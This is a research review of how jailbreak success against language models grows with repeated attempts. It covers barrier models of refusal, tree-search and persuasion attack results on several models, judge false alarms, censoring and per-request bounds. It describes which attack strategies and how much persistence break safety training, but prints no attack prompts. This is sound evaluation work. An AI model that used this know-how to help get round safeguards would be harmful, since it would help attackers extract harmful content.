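The argument starts from a model borrowed from physics, in which a response must cross a barrier to get from refusal to harmful compliance. The chance that one response to one variation of a request is a break is

p = e^(−α − η/T),

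with a maximum of 1. Here α is the part of the barrier that every variation of the request faces, η is a further part that changes randomly from one variation to the next, and T is the sampling temperature. Each request has its own α and its own typical size of η. Five numbers describe how these quantities are distributed across requests: an average and a spread for each, and the correlation between them.

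A request's effective barrier is the negative logarithm of the average of p over all variations of the request. A barrier of 2.3 corresponds to a 10% chance of a break per attempt, 4.6 to 1% and 6.9 to 0.1%. In the model, effective barriers approximately follow a bell curve across requests, which is the log-normal assumption described earlier. Under this assumption, the exponent keeps rising as the number of attempts grows.

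Biroli tested this on 400 requests from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, using the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The main experiment drew 100 variations per request and 300 responses to each variation, or 12 million responses per model. A separate run drew 10,000 variations with one response each. Most of the variations added a small amount of random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. Only someone with access to the weights can make such changes, but the same form of barrier model, with different values for its five numbers, fitted an experiment that changed characters in the prompt.

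On the smaller Qwen model, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times as many attempts would leave 79% of the unbroken requests still unbroken, and with an exponent of 2 only 1%. At larger numbers of attempts the exponent rose to around 100, which on this measure indicates an exponential fall. Biroli attributes this fall to the single hardest request, which by then accounted for most of what remained. Random subsets of the 400 requests support the explanation, because the curves for smaller subsets turned exponential sooner. A change in the law governing the model should not depend on how many requests were tested.

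The 7-billion-parameter model gives cleaner evidence that the exponent drifts. Its exponent rose steadily from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000, and from 0.13 to 0.65 with a stricter judge. The size of the test set can explain little of this rise, because no single request made up more than half of the unbroken share up to 5,000 attempts.

Biroli's model also predicted results over many attempts better than the Beta distribution did. Both were fitted to the main experiment's 100 variations per request. Biroli's estimates of the share of requests still unbroken between 100 and 10,000 attempts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.6 to 1.9 for the Beta model. Under the stricter judge, the factor was below 1.1. Biroli's fit used all 300 responses to each variation, or 30,000 per request, far more than the 100 attempts per request that SABER used. The comparison doesn't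 contradict SABER's good results, because SABER extrapolated only to 1,000 attempts and measured error in percentage points, which gives little weight to the last few unbroken requests. For a test that stops at 1,000 attempts, either method may be good enough.

The case against a fixed exponent is therefore fairly strong, at least for random variations, and the low forecasts of Hughes and colleagues and of SABER fit it too. The case against Halder and colleagues is weaker, because Biroli did not test strong adversarial text and says that the barrier model does not cover the optimisation methods that produce it. Such text could plausibly raise every request's p well above zero. The exponential fall would then be real and would remain however many requests the testers added. Repeating Halder and colleagues' experiment with request sets of different sizes would help to settle this. If the exponential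 part began later with larger sets, Biroli's explanation would apply there as well.

### How far the judges' breaks were real

Errors by the judge can also produce an exponential fall. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of the safe responses to every request, then every request appears to have a p of at least 1% and to succeed after enough attempts. Something close to this happened in Biroli's experiment.

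The main judge, a small safety classifier called Granite Guardian, flagged 4.4% of the 3-billion model's responses, while HarmBench's own classifier flagged only 0.3% of them. Biroli then labelled 500 responses by hand, without seeing either judge's verdict, and counted a response as harmful if it supplied even part of the requested content. After weighting for how common each type of verdict was, 14% of the responses flagged by Granite Guardian were harmful by this standard, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier and 88% of those flagged by both.

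Granite's flags were least reliable on the hardest requests. Among the 20 requests it flagged least often, only 2 of 97 audited responses that Granite alone had flagged were harmful. In the 10,000-attempt run, Granite recorded at least 90 breaks for each of the 400 requests, but 5 requests never broke according to the HarmBench classifier, and 39 never broke when both judges had to agree. The exponential end of Granite's curve, which began at around 100 attempts, therefore mostly measured how often Granite wrongly flagged responses. The rising exponent also appeared with the HarmBench classifier, so it does not depend on this error.

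Strict judging, by contrast, misses harmful responses. Of 96 labelled responses that both judges had passed as safe, 3 were harmful. The judges passed nearly 96% of the four million responses in the run, so if that rate holds, they missed around four times as many harmful responses as they caught between them. With only three harmful responses in the sample, this estimate has a wide margin of error. The audit also had a single labeller and covered one model. Absolute success rates from this experiment could be too high or too low, and comparisons made with the same judge are more reliable.

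### Before and after training

Biroli ran the attack on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, a comparison that bears directly on what safety training does. The strength of the noise was the same in both cases, and Granite was the judge. The percentages below are calculated from the fitted barriers.

| Version | Mean barrier | Spread (standard deviation) | Typical p | p for the middle two thirds of requests |
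|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.72 | 0.32 | 49% | 35% to 67% |
| After training | 4.40 | 1.76 | 1.2% | 0.2% to 7% |

Training cut the typical probability that a single attempt succeeds by a factor of about 40. It also made that probability vary much more between requests. Before training, the probability at the top of the middle range was about twice that at the bottom, and afterwards it was more than 30 times as high. After training, an attacker would need about nine attempts for an even chance of breaking a request at the easy end of that range, and about 330 at the hard end. If the bell curve also fits requests outside that range, around 2% of requests would still break in more than 40% of attempts, almost as often as a typical request did before training.

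This unevenness is enough to explain why some requests break quickly while others withstand many attempts. The fitted values imply that the attack succeeds on between 5% and 6% of requests on the first attempt and on about 93% within 1,000. If training had given every request the same barrier of 4.40, only 1.2% would break on the first attempt, and almost none would withstand 1,000 attempts. A single training process that protects some requests much better than others can therefore produce what looks like a thin layer of safety over a solid one.

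The factor of 40 is specific to this test. Biroli set the noise strength so that the typical request would break in 1% to 5% of attempts on the trained model, and weaker noise would have given a lower rate. The training also taught the model to follow instructions and hold conversations, so refusal training may not account for the whole difference. The HarmBench classifier did not rescore the untrained version, and Granite may have raised more false alarms for one version than for the other. All the models in the study are small and open, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the much larger systems that companies now deploy.

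Models with similar average barriers can also resist in different ways. Llama 3.1 8B had a mean barrier of 2.75 and Gemma 2 9B one of 3.03, which correspond to typical success probabilities of about 6% and 5% per attempt. In Llama, most of the barrier depended on the variation. For a typical request, the most effective variations would succeed about 60% of the time, while most others would rarely succeed. In Gemma, nearly all of the barrier was common to every variation, and even the best ones would succeed only about 7% of the time. Llama's weakness was closer to a gap in what its safety training covered, while Gemma's was closer to a refusal that is slightly unreliable for any wording. Biroli could distinguish these two patterns by sampling 32 responses to each variation.

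The barrier experiments reveal little about reach, because Biroli stopped every response after 96 tokens. A model that would stop a harmful answer at the hundredth token and one that would finish it would both have counted as jailbroken. The low probabilities after training show that the model seldom begins a harmful answer under this attack, but not what it would do after beginning one.

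## When step-by-step attacks first succeed

When Franco ran tree searches against two recent Anthropic models, more than half of the successes came at the first step. Later steps ought to work better than the first, because a step-by-step attack, unlike a best-of-N attack, can adapt to the target's replies. Franco calls the successes "front-loaded" and infers that the models' deeper refusal behaviour is stable. The chance of success did fall after the first step, but this could have several causes, and the searches were too short to show what a longer attack would achieve.

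### The AI4I study

Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I). The study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. The requests fall into 55 subcategories under ten categories, including fraud, cybersecurity and child safety. Uncensored open-weight models wrote the attacks, so that refusals by the attacker would not distort the results.

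The four attacks differed widely in how many attempts they could make. Tree search ran for up to three steps, keeping four promising prompts at a time and writing three revisions of each. The simpler iterative attack could revise its prompt up to 12 times in each of eight parallel streams. Persuasion made one attempt per request, and static obfuscation made six, each with a different disguise.

During the attacks, a scoring model flagged responses that looked harmful. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed every flagged response, and Franco counted a success only when at least four of them rated it harmful. One judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated only 20% of the reviewed responses harmful, while the others rated between 58% and 67% harmful. Most successes therefore required all four of the other judges to agree.

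| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Simpler iterative attack | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The simpler iterative attack covered only 38 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

### Fewer successes after the first step

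Franco recorded the step at which each successful tree search first succeeded. On Fable 5, 247 of 477 successes came at step one, and on Fable 5.1, 364 of 670 did. Franco plots the first successes at each step as a share of all searches. That share would fall slightly even if the hazard, the chance of success at a given step for a search that has not yet succeeded, stayed the same, because fewer such searches would remain at each step. With a constant hazard of 3.16%, for example, the shares at the three steps would be 3.16%, 3.06% and 2.96%.

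A better test is to compare the number of later successes with the number expected if the hazard had stayed at its step-one level. On Fable 5, 7,579 requests remained after step one. At a constant hazard, about 239 of them would have broken at step two and 232 at step three, or 471 in all, but only 230 did.

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests attacked | 7,826 | 7,826 |
| Successes at step one | 247 (3.2%) | 364 (4.7%) |
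| Later successes expected at a constant hazard | 471 | 678 |
| Later successes observed | 230 | 306 |

The hazard fell by more than half after step one, averaging about 1.5% for Fable 5 and 2.1% for Fable 5.1 over steps two and three.

The totals in this calculation differ from those in the revised results, which list 393 tree-search successes for Fable 5 and 685 for Fable 5.1. The total of 477 for Fable 5 comes from the first version of the study, which required two of three judges to agree. The stricter panel used for the revised results could have removed more successes from one step than from another, but this is unlikely to change the conclusion. Even if all 84 of the lost successes had come from step one, a constant hazard would have produced about 316 later successes, well above the actual 230. The difference of 15 for Fable 5.1 is too small to matter.

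Franco also writes that additional iterations "buy the attacker little", which is harder to accept. Steps two and three were less productive than the first, but they still nearly doubled the number of requests broken on Fable 5, from 247 to 477, and raised it by 84% on Fable 5.1.

### Why the hazard might have fallen

Differences between requests could explain the whole fall in successes after step one. Suppose that about 600 of the 7,826 requests had a 41% chance of breaking at each step and the rest had none. The expected successes on Fable 5 would be about 247 at step one, 145 at step two and 85 at step three. This matches the observed results, which were 247 successes at step one and 230 at the later steps combined. Real requests surely vary more gradually, but the study's results are good evidence that they vary a lot. On Opus 4.8, tree search succeeded on 18.6% of child-safety requests,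 compared with 8.5% of requests overall. On Fable 5.1, persuasion succeeded on 45.6% of psychological-manipulation requests, six times its overall rate.

The attacker may also have used its best ideas first. If every request were equally hard, an opening set of prompts that worked 3.2% of the time and revisions that worked about 1.5% of the time would produce the same totals. Franco ran only one search per request, so the results cannot distinguish this explanation from differences in difficulty between requests.

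A tree search writes its first prompts before it sees any reply. On Fable 5, those prompts succeeded on 3.2% of requests, compared with 0.42% for persuasion, which also makes no use of replies. The two figures come from different judging panels, and the first step of a search can include several prompts. Even so, much of tree search's advantage over persuasion seems to have existed before the attacker could adapt. Half of the successful attacks worked before any rewriting, so Franco's explanation, that they succeed by rewriting in response to refusals, cannot account for that half.

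The steps probably also differed in how many prompts they sent. If a search grew from a single starting point and discarded nothing before sending it, the settings would allow three prompts at step one, nine at step two and twelve at step three. The success rate would then fall much more steeply per prompt than per step. On Fable 5, each prompt would have had about a 1.1% chance of success at step one and about 0.15% later. If the search began with many separate prompts, the extra tries at step one would explain part of the fall per step. A curve plotted against the number of prompts sent would show how steep the fall per prompt was.

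These explanations could all be true even if the model has no deeper layer of refusal for the attack to reach at step two or three. In a standard tree search, each prompt opens a new conversation. The attacker remembers the earlier replies but the target does not, so the target is in the same state at step three as at step one. The only things that change are the wording of the prompt and which requests have not yet succeeded.

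Three steps are too few to show that this remaining resistance is stable. After step three, 94% of requests on Fable 5 and 91% on Fable 5.1 were unbroken. These requests are censored, meaning the data don't show whether or when they would break. Suppose, in the earlier example with 600 easy requests, that each of the other 7,200 or so had a 0.1% chance of breaking at each step instead of none. These harder requests would add only about 22 successes over three steps, too few to notice in these data, but about 63% of them would break over 1,000 such steps. The results are equally compatible with requests that this attacker could never break and requests that it would break over many more steps.

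### What separated the three models

Tree search and persuasion were the attacks that Franco ran in full against all three models. Their combined success rates were 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Much of Fable 5's advantage came from not replying. It responded to 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Franco therefore also calculated each model's success rate among the prompts it answered.

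| Attack, answered prompts only | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Among answered prompts, tree search worked about equally well against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The original rates fairly describe what an attacker obtained, since a missing response is as useless to an attacker as a refusal. They are a less certain guide to refusal training, because a filter or another part of the service might have caused the missing responses. The rates among answered prompts could also mislead, because Fable 5 may have given no response to the most dangerous requests, in which case the requests it answered were milder than those Opus 4.8 answered.

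The hazard still falls when we exclude the searches in which Fable 5 did not answer. The published rates imply that it answered in about 4,050 of the tree searches. If the hazard had stayed constant, about 450 of these would have succeeded after step one, still almost twice the 230 observed.

Persuasion separated the models far more than tree search did. Among answered prompts, persuasion was more than 13 times as successful on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. A single persuasive rewording was nearly as successful as a full tree search on Fable 5.1, but only about a twelfth as successful on Fable 5. This looks like a gap in what Fable 5.1's safety training covered, because the model resisted prompts found by search almost as well as Fable 5 did but answered many persuasive wordings that Fable 5 refused. Giving each model a single score for depth of refusal would not capture this difference.

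However, Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, because the earlier one was no longer the strongest available. In the tree searches against Fable 5.1, the attacking model also scored the replies, whereas a separate model had scored them for Fable 5. Some of the apparent decline in resistance from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may therefore come from a better attacker. But a stronger attacker would probably raise success rates for most kinds of request, and the changes were uneven. The combined success rate on child-safety requests was almost the same, at 5.15% for Fable 5 and 5.02% for Fable 5.1. On misinformation, Fable 5 was the weakest of the three models.

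A quick success does not necessarily mean that the model failed to refuse. Some of the Fable 5.1 responses mentioned earlier began with a refusal, the opening that safety training is supposed to favour, and then supplied the harmful material. In these responses, the failure came after the opening, regardless of which step of the attack produced the prompt.

### Repeating a prompt without learning from it

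A falling hazard can appear even when the attack never changes and the model has no memory of earlier attempts, so it does not show that the model's refusals hardened as the attack went on. In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) sent 60 HarmBench requests to each of three small models. Each request was repeated word for word, in a new conversation every time, until the model gave a harmful answer or had received the request ten times.

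| Model | Unbroken after 5 attempts | Unbroken after 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92% | 90% |
| Qwen3 4B | 97% | 93% |

For Phi-3 Mini, the percentages correspond to 26 requests first answered in the first five attempts and 5 in the next five. If every request had had the same chance of being answered on every attempt, the model would have answered about 15 of the remaining 34 in the next five. Each attempt began from the same state, so the model could not weaken or recover between attempts, although Topol describes the early ones as a critical window in which its safeguards weaken. The fall must come mainly from differences between requests, which were large. Phi-3 Mini eventually answered 80% of the requests for misinformation but only 25% of those for help with illegal activities.

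Topol reports roughly constant hazards for the other two models, but these estimates are based on very few breaks. Llama had six in total, five of them in the first five attempts, and Qwen had four, two in each half. Numbers this small could fit either a constant hazard or a substantial fall. In a separate check, the judge also disagreed with human labels in 17% of cases and gave no clear verdict in another 6%.

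Topol suggests that a model whose hazard falls quickly may suit brief, monitored interactions, and that one with a low, constant hazard would be better for long-running applications. An experiment that starts a new conversation for each attempt cannsupport that advice, because it measures how often the model answers the same prompt from a fresh start and doesn't measure how the model behaves late in a long conversation.

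Talokar and colleagues test AI agents with a method that falls between blind repetition and a fully adaptive attack. One model writes a batch of ten plans for a harmful task without seeing the agent's replies. A second model tries one plan at a time in a conversation of up to ten turns with the agent, adapting its messages within that plan. If the plan fails, it moves to the next.

The later plans added little. The main score is the share of a task's requirements that the agent fulfilled, based on its best result across all the plans tried. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16.0% with a single direct request, 28.0% after up to five plans and 32.3% after up to ten. For all five agents tested, the second five plans added between 3 and 5 percentage points. All the plans were written before testing began, so none could build on another's failures, and the small gains don't show that the agents can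 withstand an attacker who improves. The gains may have been small because the obvious plans came first or because the easier tasks were finished early. Researchers could check the first explanation by shuffling the order of the plans.

Talokar and colleagues also propose a single number for how early the breaks came. They calculate the share of tasks broken so far after each plan, then add up the shares. Suppose two agents each break on half of the tasks within ten plans. If one agent's breaks all came at the first plan, its total would be 5, and if the other's all came at the tenth, its total would be 0.5. The measure usefully distinguishes agents with the same final success rate, but it doesn't show why the breaks came when they did.

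A low hazard is not always a sign of safety. For the agent built on Qwen3-Next, the hazard for attacks in Telugu was 44% to 74% of the hazard for attacks in English (95% confidence interval). After reading the conversations, Talokar and colleagues concluded that the main reason was probably that the agent used its tools incorrectly in Telugu. It often tried to help but failed to complete the task.

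### When the model remembers the conversation

In a continuous conversation, earlier turns can change the target as well as the attacker. The largest survival study of this kind concerns factual consistency rather than harm. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) analysed 36,951 turns of conversation with nine models. In each conversation, the model first answered a question correctly, then faced up to eight prompts pressing it to change its answer, for example by claiming expertise or appealing to a consensus. The study measured when the model first gave a wrong answer.

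An abrupt change in content from one prompt to the next sharply increased the hazard. Greater total change over a conversation was associated with a lower hazard, which Li and colleagues interpret as the models adapting. The association may be partly a selection effect, because only conversations that survive many turns can accumulate much change.

They also describe the risk of failure as accelerating over the conversation. If so, this is an important contrast with the AI4I results, because differences between conversations cannot make the overall hazard rise. The acceleration might occur because pressure builds up or because the later prompts are stronger. However, the evidence for it is indirect, largely that statistical models predict better when they allow the risk to change over time in this way. Also, a model that abandons a correct answer under social pressure would not necessarily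 give up a refusal under the same pressure.

A jailbreak's success rate can rise sharply over several turns even if the conversation doesn't wear down the model's defences, because each turn is another chance to succeed. *AutoAdv* (2025) attributes a rise from 35% with one turn to 86% with five to this wearing down, but five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed about 88% of the time.

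### Whether refusals help the attacker

An iterative attacker learns from a refusal that its prompt has failed, and this may help it write a better one. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which successes came late. They ran the same kind of simple iterative attack that Franco used, but against a filter that judged the intent behind each prompt and returned a refusal if it seemed malicious. The table covers only the attacks that eventually succeeded.

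| Step | Succeeded by this step | New successes at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 26% | 14% |
| 3 | 36% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 44% |
| 5 | 100% | 20% |

The figure is 100% only because it leaves out the attacks that failed. Without knowing how many failed, nobody can calculate the hazard at each step, meaning the share of attacks still running that succeed there. But between steps three and four, new successes grew by a factor of 4.4 while the number of attacks still running could only shrink, so the hazard grew by at least that factor. If the steps involved similar numbers of prompts, the prompts at step four were better at getting past the filter than those at step three.

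That is stronger evidence of an improving attacker than anything in the AI4I results, but it comes from a sample of 100, and most of the rise happened at one step. The obstacle was also a separate filter, not the target model's refusal training. The study didn't include an attacker who kept rewriting prompts without seeing the refusals, so the improvement may have come from feedback, as Zhao and colleagues argue, or from moving on to unusual wordings after the obvious ones failed.

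One proposed defence replaces refusals with harmless text that looks like a successful jailbreak, so that the attacker's scoring model stops the attack. On HarmBench requests to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it cut the success rate of the iterative attack from 57% to 3% and that of tree search from 59% to 2%. This suggests that most successes against that model depended on continuing after a refusal. It does not show that the refusals gave the attacker useful information, because stopping early removes both the feedback and the remaining tries.

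In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the two. They rebuilt five conversational attacks from interchangeable parts and compared them using the same judges and the same limits on turns, retries and strategies. The way an attack wrote its prompts made the most difference. Revising failed prompts and using better rules for when to retry or start over each brought only moderate gains. Drawing repeatedly at random from one fixed strategy could work as well as more elaborate ways of inventing new ones.

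These results suggest that much of the success that seems to come from adaptation comes from making more attempts with a good prompt writer. They don't measure the whole effect of feedback, though, because in some of the attacks the component that writes each new prompt also reads the conversation so far. Such an attack can use the model's replies even if it never revises a failed prompt.

When attacks first succeed also depends on what the attacker was built to do. A learned attacker may succeed early because its training rewarded speed. *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained such an attacker, and its successful attacks needed fewer than 1.4 turns on average.

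Longer conversations may help attackers most with the requests that short attacks fail on. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared single adversarial prompts with conversations of up to six turns on the same harmful goals. In the five categories where single prompts worked least often, moving to six turns raised the success rate by up to 44.8%. Different methods produced the single prompts and the conversations, so the gain may not come from length alone. Even so, a model that refuses a request through three steps of tree search, each in a new conversation, might still comply if an attacker builds up to the request gradually in one conversation.

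## How scoring, counting and stopping rules change the curve

Testers can change an effort curve without changing the model by choosing which responses count as breaks, how many tries each attack gets and when to stop. In one benchmark, changing the judge moved an attack from first place to last.

### How the judge changes a ranking

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on 50 harmful requests against three small open models and scored the results in three ways. The loosest method counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second used a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. In the third, a language model scored how specific and convincing each answer was and gave refusals a zero. These are the average success rates of three of the attacks:

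| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional framing | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The first two methods ranked translation first of the eight attacks, and the third ranked it last. This was partly because the models often misunderstood the task. In 31 of its 50 final responses, the model Vicuna only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, but it gives no help either. The classifier scored none of the fictional-framing responses as successes, while the language-model judge scored more than a third of them that way, so the classifier was not simply a middle setting between a loose judge and a strict one. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for the individual responses, so they could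 not tell which method was right when the three disagreed.

The choice of judge matters just as much when nobody disguises the request. In the main benchmark, Llama 2 gave one response to each of the 50 unchanged requests, and none counted as a success under any of the three scoring methods. With 100 responses per request, the check for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, the classifier 80%, and the language-model judge half. A manual review put the rate at about 42%, though the reviewer used only personal judgment. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

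### How rare false alarms become many false breaks

A judge that rarely misjudges a single response can still misclassify many requests, because one false alarm in a long run of attempts is enough to count a request as broken. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of safe responses, independently each time, and that out of 100 requests, 40 break within a few attempts and 60 never do. Each of those 60 has a 1 − (1 − 0.001)^N chance of being wrongly counted as broken within N attempts.

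| Attempts | Never-broken requests with a false alarm | True ASR@N | Measured ASR@N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 40% | 41% |
| 100 | 10% | 40% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 40% | 78% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 40% | practically 100% |

The true curve levels off at 40%, but the judge's false positives make the measured curve keep climbing, as it would if each of the 60 hard requests had a real single-attempt jailbreak probability (p) of 0.001. The judge's false-positive rate therefore limits how small a p the testers can measure.

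The 63% figure holds only if false alarms are equally likely on every request. If the judge erred one time in ten on 1% of the requests and never on the rest, its average error rate would still be 0.1%, but it would falsely count only about 1% of the never-broken requests as broken. Testers therefore need to know how the errors are spread across requests as well as how common they are.

Measured error rates are often far above 0.1%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best judge wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed jailbreak attempts in one set and 3.9% in the other. At 5.8%, a request that never breaks the model would have about an even chance of at least one false alarm in 12 attempts. That overstates the problem for a typical best-of-N run, which consists mostly of plain refusals. Refusals are usually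 the easiest responses to judge, and one of Mu's sets left them out. Even so, in Biroli's experiment, which judged complete runs, only 14% of the main judge's flags were correct.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The responses came from several attacks on four open models. The reviewers rated only 1,437 of them as harmful, even though they counted partial answers with heavy caveats. In one comparison, the best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

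The correction, which multiplies each attack's success rate by the share of its flags that were right, is crude because it treats a request with ten flagged responses like a request with one. If a fifth of flags were right, independently of one another, ten flags would give an 89% chance of at least one real break. But on a request that never breaks, all ten would be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first, which gives a human reviewer more to check. Adding more automated judges is a weaker remedy because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Even the judges on a strict panel such as Franco's may make the same mistakes as one another.

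The judge's errors can also make two equally safe models look different. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half of each model's responses are harmful and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly. For the first model, the judge identifies 76% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of the safe ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The same could happen when comparing a model before and after safety training, because training changes how the model writes and may change how often the judge misclassifies its responses.

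### Requests that never broke

In the earlier example of ten requests with three attempts each, four requests broke, after one, one, two and three attempts. The average of 1.75 makes the model look very weak because it leaves out the six requests that survived all three attempts. If all ten requests had the same p, the estimate from the four broken ones alone would be 57%, or four breaks in seven attempts. Adding the 18 failed attempts on the other six lowers it to 16%. Nobody knows when those six censored requests would have broken, but the failed attempts are still evidence about them.

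Biroli's results include an example of this error. The average barrier of 2.75 given earlier for Llama 3.1 8B, or a p of about 6%, counts the never-broken requests as censored. Dropping the hardest requests, those with too few breaks to fit individually, lowered the average to 2.05 and roughly doubled the apparent chance of a break to about 13%.

Censoring needs more care when some requests get more attempts than others. Suppose 40 of 100 requests break within 100 attempts. The testers then abandon 30 of the remaining 60 and continue with the other 30 up to 1,000 attempts, and 15 of those break. Counting the abandoned requests as unbroken gives an ASR@1,000 of 55%, and dropping them gives 79%. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Talokar and colleagues use for their curves, multiplies the shares of tested requests that survived each stage. Here 60% survived the first stage and half of those tested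 further survived the second, so an estimated 30% remain unbroken and ASR@1,000 is 70%. This works only if the abandoned requests were about as hard as the ones the testers continued with. If the testers gave up on requests that looked hopeless, 70% is too high.

Testers can also use failed attempts to set an upper limit on p for a single request. If p were 0.3%, 1,000 independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time. After 1,000 failures and no successes, testers can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 0.3%, provided that the judge missed no breaks. However, they need 1,000 attempts for every request to set this limit.

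Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, developed a way to predict a bound from the prompt alone. Their "time-to-unsafe-sampling" is the number of responses it takes to get the first unsafe one. For a new prompt X, they want a number L(X) such that

P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 90%,

where T is the prompt's true time-to-unsafe-sampling. They first train a model to predict, from the text of a prompt, how many responses it is likely to take. Those predictions may be wrong, so they check them on a separate set of calibration prompts. To save effort, they give each calibration prompt either the number of responses that its prediction calls for or none at all, and weight the tested prompts so that they also represent the untested ones. They then choose the highest bounds for which the first unsafe response comes too early on no more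 than an estimated 10% of prompts. The 90% holds up to a margin of error that shrinks as the number of calibration prompts grows.

The guarantee holds even if the first model's predictions are inaccurate, although poor predictions make the bounds less useful. But it requires testers to set the number of responses for each prompt before seeing any responses. Stopping early on a request because the refusals look firm would violate that condition.

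Davidov and colleagues tested the method by giving Llama 3.2 1B the first halves of sentences to complete and using a classifier to flag toxic completions. Using about 30 million responses, they kept the share of prompts that met their bounds close to 90%. That figure is an average over all prompts, so it may not hold for a selected group, such as the prompts with the highest bounds. It also depends on new prompts resembling the calibration prompts and on the classifier being right. False alarms would make the bounds too cautious, and missed unsafe responses would make them too optimistic. In theory the method works even when each attempt depends on earlier ones, as in an iterative attack, but the researchers did not test it on jailbreaks.

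### What counts as an attempt

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many tries each one got. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests and fictional framing on 32%. Rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while fictional framing got a single response. When the researchers cut rewriting to one search of five rounds and gave fictional framing five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and fictional framing rose to 66%. The change also cut the number of starting points for rewriting from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

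Chouldechova and colleagues found a more extreme mismatch in the number of attempts in a published comparison, where one method succeeded on 89% of requests and its rival on 31%. The first method was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the rival on a single response. With 392 attempts, a method would break nearly every request on which each attempt has a 1% chance of success.

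Attacks that draw the same number of responses from the target can also differ in effort. One attack in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark sends a single final prompt per request, after running 250 rounds of optimisation with 512 candidates in each, or 128,000 candidates in all. A curve plotted against attempts counts all of this as one attempt. Iterative attacks also call an attacker model to write prompts. Calls to a judge are part of the effort too, because someone who sends 1,000 prompts still has to find the harmful answer among 1,000 responses. A study should therefore count calls to the target, the attacker model and the judge separately, along with any optimisation.

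### Comparing with the unchanged request

Many attacks get dozens of tries, while the baseline is often a single response to the original request. A better baseline is to send the original request as many times as the attack sends its own prompts, with the same settings. Any success beyond that baseline comes from the change in wording, while the rest may need only repetition. The original best-of-N experiment used such a baseline, which helped separate unreliable refusals from gaps in what the safety training covered.

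Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 attacks and sent each one unchanged to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a temperature of 2. 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The original comparison had reported 88% for its best attack with a similar number of tries, and below 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Both probably overstate harm, because many requests were barely harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

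The settings need to match because temperature can change the curve without changing its first point. In another experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, the success rate for single responses stayed near 20% across most temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered p for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and 49 attempts gave those others enough chances to produce a jailbreak.

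### One setting or many

A request that the model refused throughout testing might still succeed under an attack the testers didn't try. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested an iterative attack with three prompt templates and an encoding attack with 36 settings. They compared the success rate of the best single setting with union coverage, the share of requests that succeeded under at least one setting.

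| Attack and model | Best single setting | At least one setting |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative, Mistral 7B | 69% | 88% |
| Iterative, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 93% |
| Encoding, Mistral 7B | 81% | 100% |
| Encoding, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 43% |

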